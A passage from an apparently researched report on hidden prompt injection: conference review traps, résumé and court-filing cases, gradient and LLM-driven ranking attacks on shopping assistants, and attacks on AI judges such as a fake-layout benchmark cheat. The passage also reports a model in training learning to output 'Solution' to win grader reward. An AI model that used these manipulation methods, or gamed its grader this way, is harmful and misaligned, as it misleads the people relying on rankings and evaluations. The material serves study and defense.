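A conference can announce that it plants hidden text without revealing the phrases. ICML's experience suggests that disclosure doesn't weaken detection much, since its method was public for most of the review period and still caught 506 people. An announcement might also deter some violations, and it would warn reviewers like Auer not to blame the authors. NeurIPS has good reason to keep its phrases secret, but that doesn't justify not telling reviewers that the organizers planted the text. By contrast, an author who hides a request for praise can't disclose it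 without defeating its purpose.

The last difference is who is harmed by mistakes. Authors who lose out to a manipulated paper have no way to appeal. When a conference's check goes wrong, it can harm a reviewer it falsely accuses or authors whom a reviewer wrongly suspects. ICML was extremely unlikely to falsely accuse a reviewer because of a coincidence, but its penalty also affected the co-authors of the 497 rejected papers, some of whom may not have known about the violation. ICML could have used planted phrases and still avoided this by punishing only the reviewers, for example by barring them from submitting the following year.

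ICML's hidden text is much easier to defend than an author's request for praise because it was neutral, it enforced a rule reviewers had accepted, and the organizers had calculated the risk of error. The NeurIPS version is harder to judge without a published error rate. A conference that mainly wants to prevent AI reviews could use IntraGuard's warning version, which reminds reviewers of the rule before they submit anything and doesn't accuse anyone. But it works slightly less often, and it alerts reviewers to the hidden text, which some may then remove.

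### Protecting AI reviewers also disables the traps

A chatbot cannot reliably distinguish an author's hidden instructions from a conference's, so any defense that makes it ignore the author's is likely to make it ignore the conference's too.

Averaged over the seven methods that Ma and colleagues tested, ChatGPT included the planted phrases 57% of the time with GPT-5.1 and 39% with GPT-5.2. In its responses, GPT-5.2 often flagged the instructions as malicious and refused to follow them. Kimi and Doubao discarded fully transparent text before the model could read it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more resistant, which may reduce these rates further, so a conference can't assume that compliance rates from early 2026 will hold in 2027.

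Ma and colleagues suggest that developers shouldn't block all hidden instructions, since some have legitimate uses. But if models followed hidden text that looked official and harmless, authors would disguise their own instructions the same way. GPT-5 already gave papers higher scores when they contained a hidden outline that resembled reviewer guidance. Developers are probably right to block hidden instructions whoever writes them, even if conferences lose a useful way to catch AI-written reviews.

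A conference can avoid the conflict within its own systems by removing authors' hidden text when papers arrive and then adding its own, but it has no such control over outside chatbots.

NeurIPS is also testing a way to make reviewers less tempted to use outside chatbots. In its *AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment*, NeurIPS (2026) gives consenting reviewers access to a language model inside the review platform, for papers whose authors also consent. For each paper, the reviewer is randomly assigned no model, a model with little guidance or a model with structured guidance. The platform records every exchange, so organizers can see how reviewers use AI without planting hidden instructions to catch them. The approved model has to ignore any instructions hidden in a paper, even though the planted phrases work only if other chatbots follow them.

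## Hidden text in résumés and court filings

Job applicants hid text from recruiters long before language models read résumés. They copied keywords from a job posting into the résumé in tiny white type so that screening software would count more matches. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Job seekers are using tricks like the 'white font' hack*, reported the trick's return in December 2024. The article cites an estimate by Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup that the trick might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés.

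By 2025, some job applicants were hiding text addressed directly to the model. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a British recruiter who turned all the type in a résumé black and found a line telling ChatGPT to praise the candidate. The applicant, Tom Oliver, got the idea from TikTok. Another applicant hid more than 120 lines of code in the file data of a headshot.

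### What hidden text can do at each stage

The effect of hidden text depends on what the employer's software does with the résumé.

| What happens to the résumé | Hidden keywords | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Software counts keyword matches | Add matches, and may lift the résumé over a cutoff | Has no effect unless its words happen to match |
| A model scores the full text | May look like evidence of skills | May change the score directly |
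| Software sorts the text into fields, such as skills and education, before scoring | Can end up in the skills field | Often drops out because it fits no field |
| A recruiter reads the extracted text | Appear as an odd list | Appears as an obvious trick |

Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, says most applicant tracking systems (the software that stores and sorts applications) show recruiters all of the text, including any that the applicant hid. He adds in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025) that most recruiters would refuse to talk to the applicant after finding hidden text. Some employers also use knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has a required license, and hidden text can't change the answers.

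### The study of 196,682 résumés

The best evidence on how often applicants hide text comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The hiring-software company hireEZ worked on the study with Duke University and three other universities, and supplied the résumés with names and contact details removed. One set contained 83,277 résumés from a candidate-matching product, dated July 2024 to November 2025. The other contained 113,405 résumés from several employers' tracking systems, going back to July 2019.

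The main detector first flags type smaller than about 4 points, text that nearly matches its background, and text that leaves almost no mark on the page. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged passages and judges whether someone hid them to influence screening. In a slower detector, a model compares the page images with the extracted text to find text that is missing from the images.

Zhang and colleagues ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand. Both detectors flagged 517 résumés, and all 100 that the researchers checked contained deliberately hidden text. Only the main detector flagged another 276, and 60 of the 100 checked from that group contained deliberately hidden text. The false alarms included decorative lettering and leftover watermarks from file converters. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged.

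The main detector flagged 2,030 of the 196,682 résumés. The rate was 1.19% in the first set and 0.91% in the second. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but they estimate that about 14% of the flags are false alarms. Removing those would reduce the overall rate from about 1.0% to about 0.9%. The true rate could also be a few times higher. A check of 100 résumés that the detector had passed found no hidden text, but that result is statistically compatible with hidden text in as many as 3% of all passed résumés.

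Most hidden text contained no instructions. Keywords, invented experience and similar material made up 90.5% of the flagged cases in the first set and 95.7% in the second. That leaves roughly 140 résumés with hidden instructions, or about one in 1,400. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke's announcement (Kingery, 2026), is therefore misleading when it describes the whole 1% as hidden instructions. The distinction also matters for detection because two general-purpose detectors that look for commands caught only 5% and 7% of known cases. None of the applicants used an optimized text sequence.

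The announcement also says the number of cases rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, while the paper shows the rate in the first set falling from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Both can be true because the sevenfold figure seems to refer to estimated monthly totals, and hireEZ was handling many more résumés by the end of that period. In the older set, the rate was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. The practice therefore predates ChatGPT, and the share of résumés using it had stopped growing by 2025.

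Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether the hidden text worked. The data contained no hiring decisions, and an experiment on a live system could have harmed real applicants. Kingery notes that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions.

### Why other estimates range from 1% to 41%

ManpowerGroup told The New York Times that it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Max Leaming, who leads its data science work, later told Dodds that the 10% applied to résumés scanned by a new AI system and that the overall share was probably below 10%. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, put the share at 1% for the first half of 2025. But in a Greenhouse survey described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey* (2025), 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using hidden prompts.

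| Source | What it counted | Result | Who supplied or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManpowerGroup | Résumés with hidden text, among those its new AI system scanned | About 10% | ManpowerGroup, from its own records |
| Greenhouse | Résumés with tricks, including hidden prompts | 1% | Greenhouse, from its own platform |
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés with hidden text that looked deliberate | About 1% | hireEZ supplied the data; a US government science agency partly funded the work |
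| Greenhouse survey | Job seekers who said they had ever used hidden prompts | 41% | Greenhouse |

The survey counted people while the other sources counted résumés, so someone who tried the trick once in 50 applications would count fully in the survey but add only one altered résumé to the other counts. Even so, the gap between Greenhouse's own two figures is hard to explain. If the 41% apply for jobs as often as everyone else, a 1% rate would mean they hide text in only about one application in 40. Some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary, visible keyword tailoring.

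In the same survey, 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught hidden prompts in résumés. Such résumés could still be rare. If 1% of résumés contained hidden text, a manager who received 25 would have a 22% chance of getting at least one.

ManpowerGroup's higher figure may reflect a broader definition, a more sensitive detector or different applicants. The company has published no error rate, so its count could include harmless artifacts like those Zhang and colleagues found. All three companies also sell services that employers have more reason to buy if they worry about fake or manipulated applications.

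None of these counts shows that the applicant knew about the text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers behind the hireEZ study, told Duke that some applicants may have used templates that already contained it. Leaming says that recruiters or résumé-sending services could also add it, and recruiters have a motive because they earn money from successful applications. A detector can flag a passage that looks deliberate but can't identify who added it.

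### Controlled tests of AI screeners

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added one sentence to one applicant's résumé, which either praised the applicant or told the model to rate the applicant above everyone else. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, five had five years and five had ten. The table gives the average number of places gained, followed by the share of rounds in which the applicant moved up.

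| Applicant with the added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2; 86% | 4.1; 85% | 0.6; 7% | 2.4; 60% |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | 1.5; 59% | 2.0; 79% | 0.1; 14% | 1.0; 49% |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | 3.0; 41% | 6.5; 93% | 0.0; 7% | 2.6; 46% |

With praise alone, DeepSeek moved the less experienced applicant in the mixed pool up by an average of 3.0 places, with a rise in 41% of rounds. The instruction had a much larger effect, a gain of 6.5 places. Five applicants out of ten can't have an average rank worse than eighth, so this gain put the less experienced applicant at about 1.5 on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake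 stronger ones.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of hidden text on 150 pairs of real job postings and LinkedIn profiles. The models labeled each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack succeeded if the label improved. One kind falsely stated that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements.

| Model | Instruction | Keywords | Invented experience | Relaxed requirements |
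|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39% | 14% | 29% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 19% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13% | 7% | 40% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 9% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 83% | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Keywords were the least effective kind of hidden text for most models, although they are the kind applicants use most. Using them makes sense if applicants expect a keyword filter or software that sorts résumés into fields. The lowest rates may partly reflect random variation between runs.

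More reasoning seems to have protected GPT-5 mini, as the attacks' overall success rate fell from about 95% to 21%. But with minimal reasoning, even a keyword list succeeded about as often as a direct command, which suggests that something unusual about the model's original labels may have inflated the results.

Mu and colleagues also looked at 19 pairs that three human annotators had all judged to be no match. The models accepted 5.3% of these candidates as potential or strong matches without hidden text and 42.2% with it, averaged across models and attacks. Hidden text can therefore help clearly unsuitable candidates as well as borderline ones.

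These experiments gave the text directly to the model, skipping the steps where a real hiring system might remove it. They also don't cover the newest models, which should resist crude commands better but may still accept a false list of skills as true. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that hidden text manipulated an unprotected screener every time, but the screener was a simulation with fixed rules, so the result doesn't show how a real model would behave.

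### Little evidence from real hiring

There is little evidence that hidden text works in deployed hiring systems, and most of it is anecdotal. One recent graduate told The New York Times that about 60 applications with her normal résumé led to one interview, while about 30 sent after she added hidden prompts led to six interviews. If both résumés had the same chance of success, a split at least this favorable to the second would occur about 0.5% of the time. But she sent the second batch later, perhaps to different employers, and reporters are more likely to hear from people for whom the trick seemed to work.

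Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success had become "incredibly slim." He has an interest in saying so, and ManpowerGroup has acknowledged that it discovers some prompts only after they get through. A better test would require an employer to add harmless hidden text to a random half of a set of test résumés and compare the results before any recruiter saw them.

### How employers respond

Some employers reject any applicant they catch using hidden text. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the e-commerce company Commercetools, finds it almost every week and turns those candidates down because she wants people who present themselves honestly. The concern is stronger for some jobs. People Matters reports that Paul Lee, the chief executive of the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of hidden text in an application for a legal and compliance position.

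Others are more lenient. Louis Taylor, the recruiter who found Oliver's hidden line, called him to discuss it and says some managers see the trick as a sign of creativity. Leaming doesn't call it malicious and considers catching it his job. ManpowerGroup keeps updating its software to find hidden text, and hireEZ has added both of the study's detectors to its products.

Deleting the hidden text and assessing the rest of the résumé is fairer than automatic rejection, since the applicant may not have known the text was there. An employer who cares about honesty can then ask the applicant about it, as Taylor did.

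### The applicants' case

Many applicants say they are only responding to a system that rejects them automatically and gives no reasons. Fame Razak, a technology consultant who added a hidden prompt, told The New York Times: "If it’s OK for them, then surely it’s OK for me." Oliver said he just needed a chance to reach a human reader.

Applicants have reason to distrust the screening. In the Greenhouse survey, only 21% of US recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. Mu and colleagues found that three models agreed on only 21% of 463 candidate-job pairs. One accepted 80% of candidates and another 20%, so an applicant's chances could depend heavily on which model the employer uses. Human judgments were inconsistent too. The three annotators gave the same label to only a third of the 61 pairs they assessed. Peditto doubts that AI rejects many people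 arbitrarily and blames a crowded job market instead.

Even if the screening is arbitrary, Razak's comparison justifies less than he suggests. An employer's use of AI might entitle applicants to write their résumés with AI, but not to conceal part of the application. The strongest case for hidden text is a qualified applicant whom a crude filter would reject for writing "spreadsheets" instead of "Excel," but that applicant can add "Excel" in ordinary black type. Applicants need to hide a word only if a human reader would object to it, for example because it is false or is one of a hundred copied keywords.

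The trick also shifts the harm to other applicants, who face the same opaque system. In the experiment by Baxi and colleagues, DeepSeek moved one of ten equal applicants up by about four places, so the other nine dropped about four places in total. The benefit nearly disappeared once at least 80% of applicants used the trick.

Efforts to stop cheating can also hurt honest applicants. When Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone trying to cheat, the share of unaltered profiles it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. Applicants have a good argument for being told when AI screens them, being given reasons for a rejection and being able to ask for human review. These measures would help everyone the system treats badly, while hidden text helps only the person who uses it.

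### Hidden instructions in a Connecticut court

In August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant for hiding instructions to AI systems in court filings, apparently the first such sanction in the United States. The litigant, Matthew Elliott, had no lawyer and was suing the New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On July 24, he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against a party that has failed to respond properly. The court's clerk had already denied an earlier request.

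The motion contained white text in three-point type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The text was an instruction for any AI model reading the document to agree with the filing and help reverse the clerk's decision. Elliott repeated the text in several places, and part of it appeared in a second filing.

Judge Walter Spader Jr. found the hidden text when he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the documents on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. He ordered Elliott to explain and warned against concealing text. Elliott then hid more, including a joke greeting and a link to a video. Some of it arrived on the morning of the hearing, according to Masnick and Moody in *Prompt injection stories*.

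Elliott said the instructions were an audit of whether the court was using AI, and that the later messages were jokes. A weakness of the audit defense is that the text asked for the ruling Elliott wanted instead of a neutral phrase. The claim that hidden requests for praise expose AI peer reviewers has the same weakness.

The judge rejected the explanation. He compared the hidden text to a private communication with the court that the other side can't see or answer (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). He also said Elliott could have addressed any AI system in plain, visible words. The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the text affected no ruling, but the judge held that the attempt itself was improper.

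Connecticut had adopted rules on AI in court filings two months earlier. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally* (Ward, 2026) reports that those rules require people to verify what an AI tool produces but don't cover hidden instructions aimed at someone else's tool. The judge relied instead on the duty of candor and the court's authority over its own proceedings. He took away Elliott's right to file electronically but let the case continue.

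Paper filing is a good remedy because white text doesn't show up on a printed page. Elliott objected that the court might scan a page with very faint gray text. That is possible, but a person could at least find that text on the paper.

404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, said it had noticed and ignored them. This is only one trial, and ChatGPT's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. It also mentioned the instructions only when asked about them, so a lawyer who asked only for a summary might never have learned about the hidden text.

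The judge also cited a Brazilian case from May 2026. Two lawyers had hidden text telling an AI system to contest their petition only superficially and not to challenge its supporting documents. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's own AI flagged the text and that the lawyers were fined about $16,000. Reports describe the court's AI as the target, but the wording would fit an opposing lawyer's AI tool at least as well, because the other side normally contests a petition.

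### When an opponent can inspect the file

A court filing goes to the opposing party, who has a strong motive to look for misconduct and can report it to the judge. Many filings are also public, so 404 Media was able to download Elliott's and find the hidden text. A rejected job applicant can't inspect the winner's résumé, and researchers normally can't inspect a competitor's confidential conference submission. They have to rely on the employer or the conference to check for hidden text.

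Access to a filing helps only if someone checks it for hidden text, and in Connecticut the judge found it. Hidden text can also target the opponent. A law firm that uses AI to summarize thousands of pages from the other side could miss a weakness in the evidence because the model followed a hidden instruction to leave it out. The law firm Alston & Bird advises lawyers to paste the text of incoming PDFs into a plain text editor before giving the files to an AI tool.

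Courts also have procedures for dealing with people they catch using hidden text. Elliott received a warning, a hearing, written reasons and a penalty limited to the misuse. An applicant whose résumé template contained hidden keywords may be rejected without a chance to explain.

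## Text optimized by algorithm to raise a product or an answer

An algorithm builds an optimized text sequence by repeatedly changing a string and keeping the changes that make a chosen output more likely. The best-documented examples come from laboratories, and none of the applicants in the hireEZ study hid such a sequence. Much of the laboratory research concerns shopping assistants, where sellers have an obvious reason to want their products ranked first.

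### Two coffee machines

Kumar and Lakkaraju ran the experiment that later studies use for comparison. They asked Llama-2 to recommend an affordable coffee machine from a catalog of ten fictitious ones, after adding a "strategic text sequence" to one machine's entry. They separately targeted the $199 ColdBrew Master, which the model had almost never recommended, and the $89 QuickBrew Express, which had usually come second.

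With the products in a fixed order, the algorithm needed about 100 rounds to move the ColdBrew Master from unlisted to first place. The QuickBrew Express took about 1,000 rounds and slipped down the list for a while before it rose. In 200 test runs for each machine, the finished sequence usually put that machine first.

In one published answer, Llama-2 called the ColdBrew Master "relatively inexpensive," recommended a $349 machine in third place, and left out a $29 French press. Llama-2 may give poor shopping recommendations even without the optimized sequence, or the sequence may have affected the ranking of other products too.

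When Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the catalog before each run, the ColdBrew Master's sequence improved its rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in nearly all the rest. The QuickBrew Express fell about as often as it rose, so its sequence had no benefit on average. Kumar and Lakkaraju then shuffled the catalog during the search as well, so that the algorithm couldn't rely on one particular order. The new sequences raised both machines' ranks much more often and rarely lowered them.

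### Turning "rank me first" into a number

An algorithm needs a number that tells it whether a change helped. The product's rank is too coarse for this, because most small changes leave it exactly where it was. Kumar and Lakkaraju instead used the probability of the text they wanted the model to write. Let *z* be that text ("1." followed by the target's name), *q* the shopper's request, *C* the catalog and *s* the added sequence. The algorithm looks for the *s* that minimizes the loss

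*L(s)* = −log *p*(*z* | *q*, *C*, *s*),

where *p* is the probability that the model writes *z* after reading the other three. The model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum over the tokens of *z*:

*L(s)* = −[log *p*(*z*₁ | *q*, *C*, *s*) + log *p*(*z*₂ | *q*, *C*, *s*, *z*₁) + …].

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Even a small gain in probability therefore lowers the loss, long before the product's rank changes.

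The algorithm optimizes the text only to make the model produce the line that names the winner. The model then writes the rest of the answer, including the words "relatively inexpensive," and tends to make its recommendation fit the name it has just put first.

### Searching by swapping tokens

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a sequence of 20 tokens allows 640,000 single-token swaps. Running the model on all of them would be far too slow, especially since the search takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

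Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which researchers first developed to get past models' safety training, narrows the choice of which token swaps to test. It starts from a row of placeholder tokens, in this case asterisks. One backward pass through the model yields a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change with each possible token at each position. The algorithm draws a batch of swaps from the most promising ones and runs the model on each to measure the real loss. It then keeps the best swap and repeats the process from the new sequence.

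Suppose the current loss is 4.20, which means the model has a 1.5% chance of producing the wanted line, and the batch contains three swaps. All the numbers here are invented.

| Swap | Loss the gradient predicts | Loss the model gives | Chance of the wanted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at position 3 | 2.70 | 4.60 | 1.0% |
| B, at position 7 | 3.30 | 3.10 | 4.5% |
| C, at position 12 | 3.60 | 3.90 | 2.0% |

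Swap A had the best predicted effect, but it raises the loss. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change, so the algorithm has to test its candidates. It keeps swap B, which triples the chance of the wanted line to 4.5%. The next round starts from a loss of 3.10 and computes a new gradient, because changing position 7 may have changed the best swap at position 12. To make the line 90% likely, the search has to reduce the loss to about 0.1.

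Because it relies on gradients, this search works only with white-box access.

### Why the first sequences were gibberish

The sequence for the ColdBrew Master consisted of fragments of English words, a Roman numeral and stray punctuation. The objective does not reward readable text, and only a tiny share of all 20-token strings are sentences, so a search that starts from asterisks and changes one token at a time has almost no chance of producing one.

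Researchers measure how odd a text is by its perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts it. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Ordinary product descriptions score around 30 in one of the studies below, while token-swapped sequences score in the thousands or higher. A fluency filter or any customer who reads the listing can therefore easily catch a seller who posts such a sequence.

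### Letting another model write the text

A second language model can write readable adversarial text without gradients. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) had an attacking model draft several passages to place at the start of a product's web page. A recommender model then ranked eight products with each draft in place. The program kept the best drafts and showed the attacking model how earlier attempts had scored, so that it could reason about improvements. The procedure, adapted from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, needs only black-box access because the ranking is the only feedback it uses.

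The researchers collected real manufacturers' pages in 50 product categories and tried to promote the lowest-ranked product in each. A product scored 8 if the model mentioned it first, 7 if second, and so on, with 0 if the model left it out.

| Recommender | Average gain in score | Gain as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
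| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Sonar Large Online, with text written for GPT-4 Turbo | 2.89 | 54% |

Pfrommer and colleagues also tested what drives rankings without manipulation. They rewrote pages so that one product's description carried another product's name, and shuffled the order. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended mainly on the name and little on the page's contents. Yet a passage inserted into the page raised the score by five points. The most likely explanation is that the passage worked as an instruction rather than as information about the product. If so, the optimization had produced a readable prompt injection, and later models that ignore such instructions should resist it better.

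### Adding fluency to the objective

Another approach keeps the gradients but changes the objective. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, minimize a weighted sum:

*E(s)* = 50 × ranking loss + 1 × fluency loss + 5 × forbidden-word penalty.

The ranking loss is the same negative log-probability as before. The fluency loss falls when the sequence uses tokens the model itself would have predicted. The penalty applies to giveaway wording such as "recommend" or "top choice."

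The search method also differs, starting from a passage the model has written and giving every possible token a score at every position. It then adjusts all the scores together, following the gradient and adding random noise that shrinks over time. After 2,000 rounds, it takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

Tang and colleagues compared their method with the two older methods on four small open models. The table shows results for the products from Kumar and Lakkaraju's dataset, with the target at a random place in a list of ten. Each cell gives the target's average rank, where 1 is best, followed by the perplexity of the added text.

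| Model | Token swaps | Text by an attacking model | StealthRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5; 2,449 | 4.0; 35 | 1.5; 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4; 21,956 | 4.3; 20 | 1.5; 110 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.5; 16,713 | 2.1; 20 | 2.1; 58 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8; 142,747 | 2.4; 14 | 2.5; 51 |

A product placed at random in a list of ten has an average rank of 5.5, so the token-swapped sequences did little to raise the target with Mistral and Vicuna unless it would otherwise have ranked near the bottom. StealthRank clearly beat the attacking model on two of the four models and roughly tied on the others.

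The researchers also varied the three weights, using the coffee machines and Llama-3.1-8B. With only the ranking loss, the text still had a perplexity of about 60, so the missing fluency term doesn't fully explain the early gibberish. Starting from asterisks and swapping single tokens must have contributed a good deal. Extra weight on fluency produced the best average rank of all the settings, 1.1, but 88% of the sequences contained giveaway words. When the text has to be readable, the easiest solution seems to be to ask openly for first place. The standard weights reduced the share of sequences with giveaway words to 6% for the coffee machines, but it was still 43% for Llama across all the dataset's products.

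### CORE and the models of 2025

Those experiments used small or old models. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. Their benchmark has 3,000 Amazon products in 15 categories, each with the ten items Amazon's search returned for it. The target was always the last item on the list.

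CORE adds one of three kinds of text to the target's listing. The first is a token sequence that starts as 20 exclamation marks. A gradient search on Llama-3.1-8B, which stands in for the commercial model, then optimizes it. The second is an argument for why a shopper might rank the products in the desired order. The third makes that argument in the past tense, as though a customer had bought the item and compared it with the alternatives.

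A model drafts the argument or the fake review, then CORE adds the draft to the listing and asks the target model for a new ranking. If the ranking isn't close enough to the desired order, a model revises the draft. The table shows how often the target product ranked first among home and kitchen products.

| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
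| Token sequence | 33% | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Argument | 81% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| Fake review | 79% | 84% | 82% | 79% |

Across all 15 categories, the best kind of text put the target first 80.3% of the time and in the top three 86.6% of the time.

The row of zeros needs some explanation. It doesn't mean that the last product was always the worst. According to Jin and colleagues, the models mostly repeated the order in which they received the products. They describe this with a simple formula for the product in position *k*:

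log *P*(ranked first) = *f* − *λk* + *c*,

where *f* is how well the text fits the request, *λ* is the penalty for each step down the list and *c* is a constant. If each step halves the probability, the tenth product is 512 times less likely to come first than an equally good product in first position. The added text has to raise *f* enough to make up for nine steps.

This makes the fluent text's success more impressive, but it also means CORE was tested against rankings that only weakly reflected the products' merits. A shopping assistant that compared products carefully might be harder to manipulate.

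Readers rarely noticed the fake reviews. Twenty people judged samples of each kind, and they thought 18% of the fake reviews were manipulated, compared with 12% of the untouched listings and 98.5% of the token sequences.

None of the four models is current in December 2026, and newer ones are better at ignoring planted instructions. That doesn't help against fake reviews, which a human shopper might also believe. Like hidden keywords in a résumé, they contain false information but no instruction.

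### AI graders that compare answers

The same objective works on an AI judge that picks the better of two answers if the attacker replaces "1. ColdBrew Master" with the verdict that names their own answer. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver as the first optimized prompt injection against such judges. JudgeDeceiver minimizes a weighted sum of three losses, which make the wanted verdict more likely, make the attack work wherever the answer appears in the list, and keep perplexity low. Kumar and Lakkaraju solved the same position problem by shuffling. The method is close to StealthRank's, but it has a requirement about position instead of forbidden words.

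Developers compare chatbots using automatic benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge, and a high rank is good publicity. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model," a program that returns the same text for every question.

When the fixed text contained only an instruction to pick it, or a claim to be accurate and complete, it won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with 805 questions. The version that worked imitated the layout of the judge's input. It made the real comparison appear to be over and supplied a fake one, with a question asking for nothing and two empty answers. The judge tended to pick the first empty answer, and the attackers had arranged the labels so that this choice counted as a win for them. They designed the text to work whether their answer appeared first or second.

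They then put an optimized string in front of this text. GPT-4's gradients weren't available, so they used random search, which tries random token changes and keeps those that lower the loss. They tuned the string on a few public questions to show that a cheater wouldn't need the benchmark's own.

| Benchmark | Imitated layout only | With the optimized string | Best verified model, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
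| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval adjusts for length to stop long-winded answers from winning. This helped the null model because its text was short. Without the adjustment, the null model's win rate was 76.9%.

The optimized string added only about ten points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, but it was essential with weaker judges. The fake layout alone won 2.9% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B, and adding the string raised both figures to about 95%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the layout misled the Llama models less because they follow instructions less well, so the string evidently exploited a different weakness.

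### Short strings that pass for correct answers

A few words are enough to fool some graders. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this by accident while training a model to solve problems. A second model, acting as grader, compared each answer with a reference solution and gave a reward if they matched. The training collapsed, and the first model began to produce only short phrases, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader accepted as correct. Because the training rewarded any output the grader accepted, it acted as a search for text that would pass.

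The researchers then gave ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of graders. The table shows how often the graders accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Grader | Average over ten strings | Worst string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
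| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper lists o1 and Claude 4 as vulnerable, but on these questions they were wrong less than 1% of the time on average. On a second set, o1's worst error rate was 10.8%. Even a low rate can matter in training. If a grader accepts "Solution" 3% of the time and the model being trained can solve only 2% of the hardest problems, answering "Solution" earns more reward on those problems than trying to solve them.

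Retraining largely fixes this weakness. Zhao and colleagues cut off 20,000 model-written solutions after the first sentence, labeled the fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained graders rejected nearly all of the ten strings, none of which had appeared among the fragments, and the 7B version still agreed closely with human graders. However, a larger retrained grader accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time on the second set of questions.

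There is less evidence of a fix for attacks that imitate the judge's input. Zheng and colleagues tried keeping the exact layout secret and filtering out odd text, but neither stopped their attack. Rejecting any benchmark entry that gives the same answer to all 805 questions would stop the null model, but the attack also worked when they appended the text to real answers from GPT-3.5. Newer judges that rank their instructions by source should resist a fake layout better, since it arrives inside the answer they are grading. A fair test would rerun the original attack on a current judge and then let the attacker adapt.

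### Why text made for one model works on another

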